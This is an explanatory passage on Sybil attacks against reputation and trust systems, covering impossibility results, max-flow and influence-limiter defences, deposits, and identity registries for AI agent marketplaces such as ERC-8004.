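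In a 2005 paper, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that rank everyone equally. A function is symmetric if it uses only the shape of the graph, so that swapping two agents' labels swaps their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if no agent can use extra names to catch up with or overtake an agent that ranked above it.

To see why, suppose A and B both trust C, and nobody trusts D. D then registers two more names, E and F, and uses D and E to trust F. The graph has two parts of the same shape, so a symmetric function must give F the same score as C. In a larger network, an attacker could copy the whole graph in the same way. Loiseau adds that the theorem still holds if an attacker can create only one extra name.

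To avoid this, a trust function has to treat some agent differently from the start. A company can use itself as the starting point, since it knows that it is not one of the attacker's identities. Trust-based mechanisms allow this because each requester can have its own trust function.

Max-flow, one function of this kind, treats each arrow of trust as a pipe with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from the company. Suppose the pipes from the company to D and C have capacities of 2 and 1.5, and the pipe from D to C has a capacity of 1. D's score is then 2, and C's is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. If D registers a hundred names and connects them with enormous pipes, none of them can score more than 2, because all their flow has to pass through the company's pipe to D. Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof, which means that no agent can raise its score by using extra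 names.

But D can still overtake C. It registers a second name that nobody trusts and moves its rating of C to that name. The flow from D to C stops, C's score drops to 1.5, and D now ranks first. Max-flow is therefore not rank-sybilproof.

PathRank, which scores an agent by its single best path from the starting point, is both value- and rank-sybilproof. If C's best path does not go through D, D cannot block it, and if it does, C cannot rank above D. But using only the best path discards useful evidence, because ten independent recommendations of equal quality count for no more than one.

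### When every name can collect

These guarantees apply to each name separately. In the max-flow example, D's hundred names can each have a score of 2. That does no harm if the company hires only the agent with the highest score, but if it gives a small job to everyone who scores at least 1, D can get a hundred jobs.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds up the gains of all the attacker's names. It studies networks in which agents do favours for one another, such as sharing files, and use reports of past work to choose whom to help. It calls a Sybil attack strongly beneficial if the attacker gains something at no cost, or if the ratio of gain to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds names. Max-flow is open to such attacks. The paper also describes max-flow as rank-sybilproof, but Loiseau's slides state the opposite,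 and the example with C and D supports the slides.

Sven Seuken and David Parkes had argued in 2011 that the problem was very general. Their theorem covers any scoring rule with three properties:

- If a chain of reported work connects an observer to a previously unconnected agent, that agent's score becomes positive.
- Agents with no connections do not affect anyone's score.
- Relabelling the other agents does not change the scores an observer gives, apart from the labels.

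The first property expresses transitive trust. An observer gives credit to an agent it has never met because that agent has worked for someone the observer knows. Useful exchanges in a large network often depend on such trust, since two agents may never meet more than once.

The proof starts with an agent J that has done some work for an observer. A stranger, K, then does enough work for J that the observer is willing to help K. But J could instead invent a name, S, and report that S did the same work. The observer would see the same graph with a different label, so it would help S too, although S had done nothing. Seuken and Parkes concluded that there is no limit to how much an attacker could gain relative to the work it had done.

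Stannat and colleagues point out that the proof leaves out the work J first had to do for the observer. If J worked for ten hours and S receives one hour of help, the attacker has worked ten hours to gain one. It can gain without limit only if it can keep adding names that each receive help, and the three properties do not guarantee this. For example, a scoring rule could split J's credit among the names, so that each additional name received less. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. The new paper replaces their theorem with two others that make stronger assumptions about how scores respond to several reports, whether side by side or in a chain.

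Sharing credit also hurts honest agents. If D's hundred contacts had to split its inflow of 2, each would score 0.02, even if all were real firms that D had good reason to recommend. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept a similar compromise in *MeritRank*. They reduce trust over longer distances and across thin connections to limit what Sybils can gain, rather than trying to keep Sybils out.

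An attacker can gain a lot even when its reputation score stays low. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalised PageRank, where scores cannot exceed 1. An attacker can still add one identity, link it to its original one with heavy arrows in both directions, and receive far more work than it has done. Designers therefore have to check what a score lets its owner obtain as well as how high the score can go.

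### Making newcomers earn their influence

Another defence is to check whether each rater's past advice was useful, rather than using the graph. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed such a system, the influence limiter, in 2007. They designed it for recommender systems, where a person wants to know which items they will like, but it works the same way for a company choosing performers.

Raters give their forecasts one at a time. Each rater has a reputation *R*, which starts very low, and an influence *β*, which equals *R* but cannot exceed 1. The system combines a rater's forecast with the existing one:

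new forecast = (1 − *β*) × existing forecast + *β* × rater's forecast.

Once the company knows whether the job succeeded, the rater's reputation changes by

*β* × (error of the existing forecast − error of the rater's forecast),

where the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose the existing forecast is 0.5 and a newcomer with a reputation of 0.01 is certain that the job will succeed. The combined forecast rises only to 0.505. If the job succeeds, the newcomer's reputation rises by 0.01 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.0025, a quarter of its previous level. If the job fails, the newcomer's reputation falls by 0.0075.

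Because of the properties of squared error, a rater's reputation never rises by more than the rater has improved the forecasts. Since reputation cannot fall below zero, the total damage a rater does cannot exceed its starting reputation plus the improvements it has already made. An agent may use one identity to make a bad forecast and another to correct it, but the first loses at least as much reputation as the damage it does, so the two together cannot gain reputation without improving the forecasts.

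The more identities the system has to withstand, the less influence it can give each one at the start. The table shows the effect on an honest newcomer who always predicts the correct outcome with certainty, when the existing forecast is always 0.5.

| Starting reputation | Names needed to do a total damage of 1 | Correct forecasts before the newcomer has full influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 21 |
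| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 42 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 62 |

The wait grows slowly compared with the number of names, but in the meantime the company makes little use of good advice. An honest rater who is sometimes wrong would wait longer. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A system that limits the damage from *n* names to *c* must discard some useful information from each honest rater, and the amount grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*.

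The guarantee requires the company to judge all outcomes honestly and by the same standard. It is also measured in forecasting errors rather than money, so an attacker could build a reputation with accurate forecasts about small jobs, then use it to mislead the company about a large one.

In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposes another system with a proven guarantee, designed to hold under extremely pessimistic assumptions. He compares most existing defences to cryptography before it became a science. Many sites keep their algorithms secret, avoid using them when the stakes are high, or rely on other information to identify malicious users.

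### Certificates and deposits

The most direct defence is to have a trusted authority issue one certificate per person or firm. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, citing Douceur's results. But Douceur does not explain how the authority can ensure that nobody gets two certificates. According to the survey, in practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

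A certificate is most useful when the rules apply to the owner instead of the name. In the two-task example, a centre that knew which names belonged to agent 1 could treat them as one bidder and pay 10. Two firms with different owners could still fool it by submitting a joint plan.

Simpler checks only slow an attacker down. Traupman mentions systems that make each new user do some computation or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. These checks discourage people from registering hundreds of accounts automatically, but an attacker needs only one extra name to carry out the attack on the VCG mechanism.

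Deposits can deter an attack if the centre has some chance of proving it. Suppose agents in the two-task example have to leave a deposit for each name they use, and the centre keeps the deposits for any names it can prove belong to one owner. Splitting the bid earns agent 1 an extra 6. If the centre has a one in ten chance of proving the fraud, it needs a deposit of 30 per name, so that the expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6 matches that gain. An honest specialist with a cost of 2 would have to leave the same 30. If the centre can never prove common ownership, it returns every deposit, because agent 1 does the work properly under both names, and the attack remains profitable.

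### Registries for AI agents

Markets in which AI agents hire one another now face these problems in practice. Software can create new agents almost for free, and many of these markets let anyone join. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such markets, has been running on Ethereum, a public blockchain, since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the standard's three registries. The first records agents' identities, the second collects feedback about them, and the third lets agents request independent checks of their work.

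An entry in the identity registry does not reveal who owns an agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity, which is a persistent entry on the blockchain, from economic identity, which belongs to whoever profits from the agent. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the infrastructure for such markets, notes more generally that tying a name to a cryptographic key does not limit the influence someone can gain by creating more names.

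Feedback is plentiful but gives buyers little information. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback up to 1 September 2026. It warns that when a few dozen addresses control the supply of feedback, the registry is no more reassuring than an empty one. A buyer who checks only whether an agent has feedback would not notice this concentration.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains and found widespread Sybil-style manipulation on all of them. Most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents. Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The standard's proof-of-payment field is optional, and the registry does not check it. *AgentValve* reports that removing suspect reviewers' feedback leaves 15.8% of rated agents with no feedback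 on the Ethereum blockchain, 77.9% on BNB Chain and 86.8% on Base.

ERC-8004 leaves buyers and outside services to deal with Sybils. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a default filter that groups reviewers by verified identity or funding source and limits how much each group can contribute to a score. It also suggests using the median rating or dropping extreme ratings. A median protects against a single absurd rating, but an attacker who supplies five of nine ratings can choose the median. The filter therefore has to run before the median is calculated, though an attacker could try to evade it by funding each name from a different source.

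Researchers disagree about whether proof of personhood, which gives each human one credential, can help. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that it does not work for AI agents, because they have no body to check and an operator can copy them at almost no cost. It lists the definition of a unique agent as an open problem and suggests that model fingerprints, statements from operators, or collateral might help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes counting the people behind the agents, by giving each person one root credential and tying every agent to such a person. If a hundred agents belonging to one person all recommended a supplier, a reputation system could then disregard their recommendations.

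The second approach seems better suited to reputation, because an owner may have good reasons to run many agents, and the harm comes from counting them as independent. It still depends on an authority that can check people, and it does not stop someone from paying to use other people's credentials.

Other designs avoid identity checks by limiting how much trust can reach an attacker, as max-flow does. In *AgentValve*, agents set limits on how far they trust one another, which also limit how much money an agent can put at risk. An attacker can create any number of names that trust one another without limit, but this does not increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. A global score has no such limit, so a buyer who relies on one could risk any amount.

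Real payments can supply the graph. For *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million payments made by AI agents over 157 days on 16 blockchains, totalling $6.1 million and averaging about nine cents each. Their system rates a provider separately for each buyer, based on the paths that connect the provider to the providers and buyers that buyer already trusts. An attacker's identities can pay one another at little cost, but those payments count only if something connects them to the buyer's network.

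Ramji and colleagues tested a max-flow rating and two looser versions against simulated attackers, from the viewpoint of 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, which made it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers have used. Real attackers may find cheaper strategies than the simulated ones. Payments averaged nine cents, so an attack on a buyer who has spent very little could also be cheap in absolute terms. An honest new provider with no connection to a buyer's network starts with no more evidence in its favour than one of the attacker's identities.
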